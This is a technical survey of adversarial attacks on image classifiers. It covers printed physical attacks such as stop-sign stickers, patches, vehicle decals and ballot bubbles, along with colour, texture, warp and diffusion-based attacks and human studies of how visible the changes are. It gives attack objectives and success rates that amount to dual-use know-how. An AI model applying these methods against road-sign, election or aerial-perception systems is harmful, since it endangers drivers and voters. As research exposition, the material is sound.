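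"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested its attack in simulation on 1,000 flat ImageNet images, each with a random target label and 1,000 random views. The views included rotations of up to 22.5° and changes of scale from 0.9 to 1.4. The classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time. For 200 textured objects that could turn to any angle, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was far lower for some objects.

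They then printed two of the objects in 3D. To prepare for real photographs they widened T to include lighting between half and twice the normal brightness, camera noise, and separate errors in the red, green and blue values. The colour errors alone could shift a value by 0.15, nearly five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down:

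| Object | Target label | Given the target label | Given another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it did not classify the turtle as a rifle, its most common labels were "revolver" and "holster". The evidence comes from only two objects and one classifier whose internals the attackers knew, but it showed that a change of viewpoint is not enough to protect a classifier.

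EOT generally needs a larger perturbation to cover a wider range of conditions, and it doesn't guarantee that the perturbation will work under conditions outside T. Some ranges are impossible to cover, because no pattern can survive a t that replaces every pixel with a random value.

### Printable colours and visible detail

Athalye and colleagues treated the printer's colour errors as one more random condition. The alternative is to penalise colours that the printer cannot make. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, introduced a non-printability score for this purpose, as part of an attack on face recognition with printed spectacle frames:

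NPS = Σ₍q∈R₎ Π₍p∈P₎ |q − p|

R is the set of colours in the pattern and P is the set of colours the printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together its distances to all the printable colours, and the sum of these products is the score. A printable colour contributes nothing, because one of its distances is zero. With only black (0) and white (1) available, mid-grey contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a near-black of 0.1 contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The attacker adds the score to the loss, which pushes the pattern towards printable colours.

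Attackers often add a smoothness term as well, usually total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. A fine checkerboard has a high total variation and a plain patch has none, so the term steers the attack towards larger areas of one colour.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed vehicle-roof decals to mislead models that analyse aerial images, using measurements of printers and cameras rather than guesses. The models were object detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel, so the results may not hold for classifiers. Each decal was 2 metres wide with 256 coloured dots across, and one camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of the scene. About seven dots (256 × 0.056 / 2) therefore fell across each camera pixel, so the optimiser had to work with a blurred version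 of the pattern.

One study printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it to find out which colours the printer could make. The printed colours were on average about 46% less chromatic (closer to grey) than the requested ones. Most earlier work had scored printability against a fixed reference palette instead.

Shrestha and colleagues optimised decals with the measured palette and with an idealised one, three times each under identical settings, and tested them on simulated aerial images. Although the measured palette has fewer colours, it made the attack reliably stronger on three of six standard segmentation models. On one of those three, the average success rate was 65.5% with the idealised palette and 77.5% with the measured one. The measured palette lowered the rate from 55.3% to 43.4% on a segmentation model that takes its class names as text, and it also made two of the four detectors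 harder to fool.

Which hues the printer offers seems to matter more than how vivid they are, though this rests on single runs against one model. Decals using palettes with stronger colours did about as well as those using the measured palette. Three other palettes matched the measured one in number of colours and lightness, and closely in colour strength, but had different hues. Their decals succeeded 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of the time. These results count against what the researchers first suspected, that duller colours help by keeping the optimiser away from detail the camera cannot capture.

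Their test with real prints was less informative. They put decals on toy cars and photographed them from above, and none of the 21 usable pairs of photographs showed a successful attack. The 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1% they used for comparison. If the simulated rate held for real prints, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time.

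### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, brought these ingredients together in an attack on road-sign classifiers. Their objective was to minimise

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E₍ᵢ₎ [ L( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), c ) ]

M is a mask that equals 1 where the attacker may place a sticker and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation δ off the background. The xᵢ are pictures of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ moves and tilts the stickers to match the sign in each picture. L is the loss on the target label c. To choose where to put the stickers, the researchers first ran the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places. They then placed the mask over those places and ran the attack again.

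They included real photographs of signs among the xᵢ, arguing that synthetic distortions alone could miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that photographing every target many times takes a lot of work, and their success with the turtle suggests that a rough simulation can be enough.

Eykholt and colleagues tested the stickers from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60°. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier recognised a clean sign from the same position. A classifier for US signs classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. Stickers resembling graffiti worked from 10 positions. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, output "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of the 15.

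The researchers also drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of these frames against the US classifier and 87.5% against the other.

These figures depend on a favourable set-up. The researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had when they designed the attack. When they used partly random crops instead, the classifiers gave the target label less often, 70% and 60% of the time, but they were still wrong at least 90% of the time. The researchers also built both classifiers themselves, so the tests do not show how a commercial vehicle would react.

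### One patch for every scene

A sticker designed for one stop sign is of little use on anything else. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed that restriction by averaging over scenes as well as viewing conditions:

max over p of E₍ₓ,ₜ,ₗ₎ [ log P(c | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is the patch. A scales and rotates it according to t, then pastes it over part of image x at location l. Because x and l are random, the patch has to work against any background and in any position. It can contain any colours, since the attacker isn't trying to hide it.

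In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed next to the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because it is more salient than any real object. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient one.

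The patch works best within 20° of upright. On a phone app whose model the researchers had not used in designing it, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. A perturbation designed to work in every scene is also weaker than one designed for a single scene, as Shrestha and colleagues found with their decals. On 24 simulated images, printable decals optimised for one image at a time always succeeded, while a single decal for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42%. The individual decals had an advantage, because the researchers tested them on the same images they had used to design them, without simulating the printer.

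An ordinary picture of a toaster was far less effective than the patch at fooling the classifier. But an attacker may not need optimisation to fool an image-text model. These models learn from pictures and their captions, and classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. In 2021 OpenAI researchers wrote "iPod" by hand on a note and stuck it to an apple, and CLIP, the company's image-text model, classified the apple as an iPod.

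### The ballot study

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) compared digital and printed attacks at a much larger scale than earlier studies in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. They trained four models to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The models ranged from a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to CaiT, a transformer with 57 million. None of them is used in US elections.

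The researchers attacked 1,000 bubbles, half of them blank and half filled, with six attacks at six budgets each. With four models, this produced 144,000 adversarial examples. They printed these on a laser printer and scanned the sheets. A neural network then removed noise from the scans before classification. For the main comparison, six election security experts examined printed examples and chose the amount of noise that a voter would not notice.

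The table gives accuracy on file and then on paper for the three attacks that mattered most:

| Model | L∞ attack | L1 attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |

An accuracy near 50% commonly means that the attack made the model misread all the blank bubbles and none of the filled ones.

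The clearest reversal was in VGG-16. The L∞ and L2 attacks fooled it on every bubble on file but had almost no effect on paper, where the weaker L1 attack did the most damage. Kamal and colleagues conclude that L1 was the most effective attack on paper for three of the four models. But L1 beat L2 by only two bubbles in a thousand for CaiT, and all the attacks had little effect on ResNet-20. For the linear model, L2 was among the strongest attacks on file and the strongest on paper. The study therefore gives better evidence that results on file do not predict results on paper than that any one norm is best for printing.

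More visible noise did survive printing and the camera. An L2 budget of 1 was enough to reduce ResNet-20's accuracy to zero on the digital images. On the printed images, accuracy was still 98.9% at a budget of 2 and fell to 51.0% at a budget of 5.

The researchers also compared the noise in the scans with the noise in the files to see whether the attacks that printed most faithfully were the most successful. They found no such pattern. By two of their three measures, the L0 attack was preserved best, yet it had no effect once printed. That comparison is not entirely fair, because at the chosen budget the L0 attack could change only one pixel and was already weak as a digital file, so even an accurate print of it would be weak.

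All six attacks optimised only the digital file, without simulating the printer, the scanner or the noise removal. An attacker who simulated these steps might achieve much more, as the 2024 experiment with faint noise suggests, so ResNet-20's high accuracy on printed ballots does not prove that it is safe. However, the study's estimate of how many altered ballots could change an election assumes that every altered ballot works, and with noise this faint, most failed against ResNet-20 and VGG-16.

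### What the attacker controls

Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, define a physical attacker as someone who can change objects and surroundings but has no access to the sensor or the data it produces. Such an attacker can change a few things a great deal, whereas the usual norm-bounded attacker may change every pixel but only slightly. For example, a black sticker on a sign's white letter far exceeds an L∞ budget of 8/255, even though it leaves most of the sign untouched.

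The attacker can't control the rest of the scene. The background behind a road sign changes as a car approaches, and the attacker doesn't know the weather, camera or crop in advance. Success is also a matter of degree, because one object appears in many photographs and the attack may work in only some of them. Eykholt and colleagues expected that a self-driving car would take a majority vote over several frames, so fooling the classifier on a single frame would achieve nothing.

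How well a perturbation must be hidden depends on who will see it. Brown and colleagues note that many systems run without anyone checking the images, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art. A sticker on a road sign, however, stays in public view for as long as the attack lasts. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore confined their patches to the edges of the sign, away from the numbers and arrows that drivers look at. Others have disguised the change as rust, snow or shadow.

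## How can a change of style, colour or shape fool a classifier?

An attacker who changes every pixel separately has to keep each change small, because large independent changes look like noise. Attacks on colour, style and shape avoid this limit by changing something that many pixels share, such as the rule that maps old colours to new ones, the angle of the picture or the inputs to an image generator. These attacks preserve edges and shading, so the total change can be large while the image still looks natural.

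The altered image is x′ = T(x; θ), where θ now stands for the settings of a transformation T, and the attacker looks for

max over θ of L(T(x; θ), y) − λ·R(θ)

R is a penalty on settings that would make the image look unnatural. If T is differentiable, the attacker can use the chain rule to get the gradients for the settings from the gradients for the pixels, as in expectation over transformation.

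When pixels have to change together, each unit of change raises the loss less. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to each of 100 pixel values has size g and a random sign. Changing each value separately by 8/255, in the direction that raises the loss, raises it by about 100 × 0.031 × g, or 3.1g. If one setting moves all 100 values together, the slopes mostly cancel and typically add up to about 10g, so even a change of 25/255 raises the loss by only about 1g. Real slopes are not independent, but the attacker usually still needs a larger change, which a natural-looking transformation permits.

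### One colour rule for the whole image

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker choose a single function f and apply it to the colour of every pixel:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Two pixels that start with the same colour therefore end with the same colour. The function might turn every red pixel light red, for example. The attack stores f as a grid of points in colour space, with 25 levels each of red, green and blue, and adjusts where each point goes. Colours between grid points take a weighted average of the eight nearest. The attacker minimises

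L_adv + λ Σ ‖(f(gⱼ) − gⱼ) − (f(gₖ) − gₖ)‖₂

L_adv reaches zero once a wrong class outscores the correct one. The sum runs over neighbouring grid points gⱼ and gₖ, and penalises the attacker for moving similar colours in different directions. Without this penalty, the single function could change many pixels almost separately, because the grid has 15,625 points and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels.

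The attack may change each colour value by at most 0.1, or about 25/255, which is three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. It cut the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 5.9%. A version that works in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, cut accuracy to 3.0% with less visible changes. Ordinary pixel noise of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero.

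Removing the colour from images does not protect a classifier from this attack. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that first converts every picture to black and white, and the CIELUV attack still cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%, evidently because the function f can lighten and darken colours as well as change their hue.

They also proved that combining a colour rule with pixel noise produces images that neither could produce alone. For example, suppose a grey picture is darkened by 20% and one pixel is then brightened by 0.03. Pixel noise with a budget of 0.03 can't produce the darkening unless the picture is nearly black, and uniform darkening can't change one pixel differently from the rest.

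### Recolouring by region

A single colour rule applied to the whole image changes a blue car and the blue sky behind it in the same way. *ColorFool* (2019) instead divides the image into regions, such as sky or vegetation, and recolours them separately. According to *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), ColorFool leaves lightness unchanged and picks new colours at random, from natural ranges where people would notice an odd colour and from the full range elsewhere. It repeats this until the classifier makes a mistake. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) also fine-tunes the result using gradients from a substitute model.

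Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, left the choice of natural colours to a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. Besides the photograph, the network takes colour hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen positions. The attacker adjusts the hints h and their positions m to minimise the classifier's loss on a target label c:

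min over h, m of L( F(C(x_L, h, m)), c )

C is the colouring network, F is the classifier and x_L is the lightness of the original image. The colouring network has learned that colours are smooth within an object and change at its edges, so its mistakes look like plausible colours instead of noise. To keep the colours plausible, the researchers fixed them in regions where the network was confident, such as grey roads, and let the attack recolour objects such as umbrellas.

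This attack made ResNet-50 output the target label 99.8% of the time on images from ten ImageNet classes. An earlier method that shifts hue and saturation at random succeeded 1.2% of the time. The largest change to any colour value averaged 0.448, nearly 29 times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Even so, people shown each altered image beside its original picked the altered one as real 47% of the time. They picked images altered with pixel noise 33% of the time, although the noise had a smaller maximum change of 0.347.

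When the researchers removed the hints and let the attack change the colouring network itself, the colours became less realistic but more revealing. With "golf cart" as the target label, the attack tinted the whole picture green, like a golf course. With "tench", a fish, it turned a grey road blue, and the classifier gave the image that label although a car was plainly visible.

### Borrowing a texture

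Bhattad and colleagues also built an attack that copies texture from another picture. It describes texture with a Gram matrix, the standard tool of style transfer. Each filter in an image network produces a map of where it responds, and for filters i and j the matrix entry is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ fᵢ(p) · fⱼ(p)

where p runs over positions in the picture. If one filter responds to stripes and another to orange, the entry is large when stripes and orange occur together. Because the sum discards position, it makes no difference where in the picture that happens.

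The attack changes the image to minimise

α · (distance between Gram matrices) + β · (loss on the target label)

One attack takes texture from a picture of the target class that already resembles the image under attack. It stops after 14 optimisation steps because the image would otherwise start to look like a painting. It compares adjacent layers of the network instead of using each layer alone, which gave more natural results. The attack made ResNet-50 predict the target class 98% of the time.

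### Warps and rotations

A classifier can also fail when every colour stays the same and only the positions move. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave each pixel p of the new image a small displacement (Δuₚ, Δvₚ), which determines where in the original it takes its value from. If that place falls between pixels, the value is a weighted average of the nearest four. The attack minimises

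L_adv + τ Σₚ Σ₍q next to p₎ √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

The second term penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently, so the picture bends smoothly. Moving the whole picture sideways costs nothing under this measure.

Shifting a black-and-white edge by even a tenth of a pixel changes a pixel value there by 0.1, over three times the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10. The displacements that Xiao and colleagues found were largest near the edges of objects. Their attack succeeded on 99.56% of attempts against a small CIFAR-10 network and 98.84% against one with about 100 times as many weights. People found the altered images almost as realistic as the originals.

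Rotations and shifts are simpler still. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed the attacker three settings: an angle of up to 30° and a shift of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. They compared three ways of choosing the settings:

| Search method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
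| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Every point on a grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random choices of angle and shift fooled the classifiers more often than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets. The loss as a function of angle and shift has many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck, unlike the loss for pixel noise. A defence that looks robust to rotations under a gradient attack may therefore fail completely under a simple grid search.

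Cropping alone does not explain the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that no part of the image was lost, the grid search still cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6%.

### AdvCam and style as camouflage

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, designed AdvCam to hide the large changes that physical attacks need, by making them resemble something ordinary, such as rust, snow or a stain. The attacker chooses a region of the image and a reference picture for the style, then minimises

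L = L_style + L_content + L_smooth + λ · L_adv

- L_style is the distance between the Gram matrices of the altered image and the reference picture, summed over the layers of an image network.
- L_content is the distance between the deeper-layer outputs for the altered image and the original, which keeps the object recognisable. It is optional when the region has no content of its own.
- L_smooth is the smoothness term familiar from other printed attacks.
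- L_adv rewards the wrong label.

For printed versions, AdvCam also simulates rotation, resizing, colour shifts and random backgrounds. Its formula uses the condition in which the attack does worst, rather than an average over all of them.

Duan and colleagues designed the attacks on one VGG-19 network and tested them on another VGG-19 trained separately. Of 150 attempts to produce a particular wrong label in digital images, AdvCam succeeded in 122, PGD with a budget of 16/255 in 132 and an adversarial patch in 101. People called the AdvCam images natural about as often as the PGD ones and far more often than the patches. Enlarging the altered square from 40 to 120 pixels a side raised the success rate by up to 40%.

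The camouflage can work without touching the object. An altered price tag made the classifier label a revolver "toilet tissue", and posters on a wall made it label a minivan in front of the wall "traffic light".

The physical evidence is thinner. Duan and colleagues printed their patterns and took 20 photographs of each from different angles and distances. In their examples, the classifier labelled a stained street sign a "barbershop" and a jersey with a cartoon logo an "Irish terrier". PGD failed on the jersey even at a budget of 128/255. These examples show that camouflaged attacks can work when printed and photographed, but the researchers report no overall success rate for the photographs.

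### Editing with diffusion models

AdvCam's attacker has to pick a style and a place for it. A diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, can supply natural-looking changes by itself. It learns to remove noise from pictures, and it creates a new one by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. To edit an existing picture, one adds only part of the noise:

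z_t = α(t)·z₀ + σ(t)·ε

Here z₀ is the picture in the model's compressed form, ε is random noise and t, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the edit. The model then removes the noise and redraws the lost detail. The result is close to the original when t is small, but may contain new objects when t is large.

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attack of this kind, which adds a few small PGD steps after each denoising step. The next denoising step removes the conspicuous part of the adversarial noise and leaves subtler changes in shape and texture. A mask limits changes to the main object more than changes to the background. The attack fooled leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard nearly 100% of the time.

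Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, removed the need for gradients. Their attacker learns only whether the classifier's answer is wrong, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a strength t, starting at 0.3, and draw up to 50 random noises.
2. For each noise, make a quick one-step guess at the finished picture and ask the classifier about it.
3. When a guess fools the classifier, adjust the noise to bring the guess closer to the original while keeping the error.
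4. Denoise fully and check again. If the error has disappeared, repeat from the edited picture at a lower strength. If no noise worked in step 2, raise the strength.

With about 1,000 queries per image, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of images. The altered images fooled three other models 59.5% of the time on average. An older attack that searches directly among pixels used 20,000 queries, and its images fooled the other models only 8.2% of the time.

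Nearly all of this success depends on strong edits. In a test without step 3, the attack succeeded on 5.6% of images when t could not exceed 0.3, 35.5% at 0.4, 75.4% at 0.5 and 97.3% at 0.6. The usual measures of image quality also rank this attack and the pixel attack differently. The edited images looked more like photographs overall, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 68, against 126 for the pixel attack. FID compares the overall statistics of two collections of images, and lower is better. But the edited images were less like their own originals, scoring 0.144 against 0.052 on LPIPS, which measures how far each image is from its original.

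Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this drift in *ObjectAdv*. Their diffusion model redraws the picture in 50 steps, and the picture's true category, such as "lorikeet", guides the first 45. In the last five steps, the attack switches to a similar but wrong category, such as "cockatoo", and changes only the region that contains the object.

They then asked how well earlier attacks do if only good-quality images count. The table covers six of the attacks they compared, all designed on ResNet-50. ACA, DiffAttack and AdvDiff are diffusion attacks from 2023 and 2024. The averages are over five models other than ResNet-50. PSNR measures pixel accuracy, and higher is better.

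| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average on other models | Counting only PSNR above 22 | Counting only FID below 45 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring (Bhattad and colleagues) | 97.3% | 31.1% | 23.7% | 21.4% | 0.12 |
| Natural Color Fool | 89.9% | 47.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| ACA | 90.0% | 58.7% | 6.7% | 43.8% | 0.34 |
| DiffAttack | 96.3% | 62.0% | 33.2% | 25.5% | 0.14 |
| AdvDiff | 98.8% | 62.5% | 0.3% | 44.0% | 0.70 |
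| ObjectAdv | 99.2% | 45.3% | 40.8% | 45.3% | 0.05 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the other attacks fool unfamiliar models mainly by distorting the picture, and AdvDiff's very high LPIPS supports this. But the PSNR filter is equivalent to an L2 limit. A PSNR of 22 corresponds to a typical change of 10^(−22/20), or 0.079, per colour value, which is about 20/255. A natural-looking new colour scheme can therefore fail the filter, just as an ugly distortion can. The two filters also give very different results for AdvDiff, which keeps 44.0% under one and 0.3% under the other.

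Quality figures are also hard to compare between papers. For ACA against ResNet-50, Wang and Cullina report an LPIPS of 0.137, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.336. None of these measures can establish whether an edited image of a lorikeet still shows a lorikeet.

### Do classifiers rely on texture?

One explanation for the success of colour and texture attacks is that classifiers depend on surface appearance more than people do. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to make pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and asked people and networks to choose among 16 categories. Leaving aside answers that matched neither cue, they counted how often the answer followed the shape:

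| Who answered | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Training can make a classifier rely less on texture. After ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, the share of its decisions that matched shape rather than texture rose to 81% on images where the two conflicted.

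Some newer models come much closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported 87% for a very large transformer. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reported 99% for Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, arguing that forcing a model to choose between two conflicting cues doesn't measure how much it needs either one. They instead removed shape, texture or colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. On this test, convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 relied mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and newer designs and training methods reduced that reliance.

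With β set to zero, the attack by Bhattad and colleagues copied texture without using the classifier, yet at a moderate texture weight ResNet-50 still gave the target label 99.6% of the time. (The paper reports identical figures for β = 0 and β = 0.0001 at three of four texture weights, so a transcription error is possible.) But the Gram matrices used to copy texture also capture small pieces of outline, so the result cannot show whether the classifier responded to texture or to local shape.

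A stronger preference for shape does not make a model safe from these attacks. Vision transformers usually follow shape more often than older convolutional networks, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues, the recolouring attack fooled the transformer ViT-B 97.7% of the time and ResNet-50 97.3% of the time when it was designed on the model being attacked. Natural Color Fool was less successful against ViT-B, fooling it 72.6% of the time, compared with 89.9% for ResNet-50. Texture bias may explain why some changes of style are effective, but an attacker who can compute gradients will find other weaknesses. Warps, for example, move the outlines that a shape-based classifier needs.

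### Other uses of style transfer

AdvCam gives the classifier a restyled image, whereas *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses style transfer only while designing the attack. The aim is ordinary pixel noise that fools models the attacker has no access to. At each step, the method makes several restyled copies of the image, blends them with the original, adds random noise and averages the gradients. Noise that works across many styles is less likely to depend on the quirks of one model. Against adversarially trained models, the method beat the best earlier methods by an average of 7.45%. The final image contains only faint noise within an L∞ budget, so the attack's success is evidence about transfer between models, not about whether a classifier can cope with a new style.

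Stylized-ImageNet, a stylised test set of repainted pictures made by Geirhos and colleagues, is the same for every model, and nobody adjusts the pictures to make a particular model fail. Accuracy on it therefore measures robustness to distribution shift, and a model that scores well may still fail on a style that an attacker finds by searching.

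## Do people still see the same thing in the altered image?

An attack exposes an error in a classifier only if people still give the altered picture its original label. Papers on attacks often check something else, such as whether the picture looks natural. Three properties are easy to confuse:

- **Label:** people still name the same object.
- **Realism:** the picture, seen on its own, looks as if nobody has altered it.
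- **Detection:** people who compare the picture with the original can find a change.

A recoloured car can look obviously different from the original but still look real and keep its label. If editing a photograph of a lorikeet turns the bird into a realistic cockatoo, a classifier that labels it a cockatoo is right.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered image that keeps its label, fools the model and looks about as unmodified to people as real images do. The last condition matters to an attacker who must avoid suspicion, but a classifier that misreads a stop sign with an obvious sticker on it is still wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, also object to making invisibility part of the definition, because changing a person's answer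 means changing what that person perceives, so adversarial examples for people would be impossible.

Attack papers that check whether the label still applies tend to ask very few people. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five hired annotators voted on whether two images showed the "same item". They were told to answer yes if the overall shapes closely matched, and to ignore added or missing accessories. These instructions make the votes more consistent, but they also fix in advance part of what the annotators were meant to judge.

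### Can people spot the alteration?

SCOOTER is a procedure for measuring realism with enough participants to support a statistical conclusion. Fazlija and colleagues applied it to six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The attacks turned 2,966 ImageNet photographs into 6,924 images that fooled the classifier.

Participants first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. Each then saw 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time, and rated them from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further items were used to check their attention. Of the 599 people invited, 346 produced usable results, for a total of 34,600 ratings.

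The statistical test is unusual because the attacker hopes to find no difference between real and altered images. An ordinary test that fails to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists, since a small study could easily miss one. Fazlija and colleagues therefore assumed that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than 0.2 points, then checked whether they could reject that assumption using the ratings they collected. They could not reject it for any of the six attacks.

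| Attack | Kind | Success on the classifier | People's rating, altered images | People's rating, real images | GPT-4o's rating, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 |
| Recolouring (Bhattad and colleagues) | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 |
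| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Even for AdvPP, the most convincing attack, the ratings of real and altered images differed by 1.1 points, over five times the tolerance. AdvPP also fooled the classifier least often. Natural Color Fool fooled it most often, but people found its images the least convincing. Newer methods were not always more convincing. SemanticAdv only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, yet its images were rated better than those of four more elaborate attacks.

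The result for recolouring looks very different from that of the earlier test by Bhattad and colleagues, in which people picked the altered image as the real one almost half the time. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that their robust classifier forced the attack to make more obvious changes, or that earlier papers chose flattering examples. Their participants had also just read an explanation of how people alter images, so they knew what to look for, whereas someone scrolling past the same picture might not notice anything.

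A full study of one attack with human participants costs about £215, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o can rate every image for about $5. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the attacks, but to only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. It did worst on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot, where a cheap substitute for human raters would be most useful.

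Standard measures of image quality did worse still. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one score, Natural Color Fool ranked first, although people found its images the least convincing. Sample size may explain part of this. Several of the measures compare whole collections of images, and one of them, the Fréchet distance, tends to give small collections worse scores. There were over 2,700 images from Natural Color Fool and only about 240 from AdvPP. TOPIQ, which scores each image separately, matched people's ratings best, but the correlation rarely exceeded 0.3.

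These ratings don't show whether people would still give the altered images their original labels, because the participants never had to name the object. This limitation matters most for ACA, which, according to Fazlija and colleagues, produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

### When pixel noise changes the label

Norm-bounded noise is supposed to be too small to change an image's correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 is not always small enough to ensure this. They were studying why robust accuracy was still far below 100%, and whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

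They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results, and B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but more computing power does not reduce E. Even for artificial images of perfect quality, E was about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

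Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching that limit by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their own best network, with a robust accuracy of 73.7%, needed a little over 10^21. The forecast extends the curve about a billionfold beyond the data, and it assumes one type of network and today's training methods. A better method could change how much computation is needed. But if the attack destroys the information that identifies the object, no method could recover the label except by luck.

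To see whether this was happening, they looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team labelled each one and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they were also right about all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the limit the formula predicts.

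The match is less convincing than it looks, because the three people knew the purpose of the study and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The same people also got more than one in ten of the clean versions wrong, because CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and some are hard to recognize even unaltered. So the attack did not cause all of the missing 9.5%.

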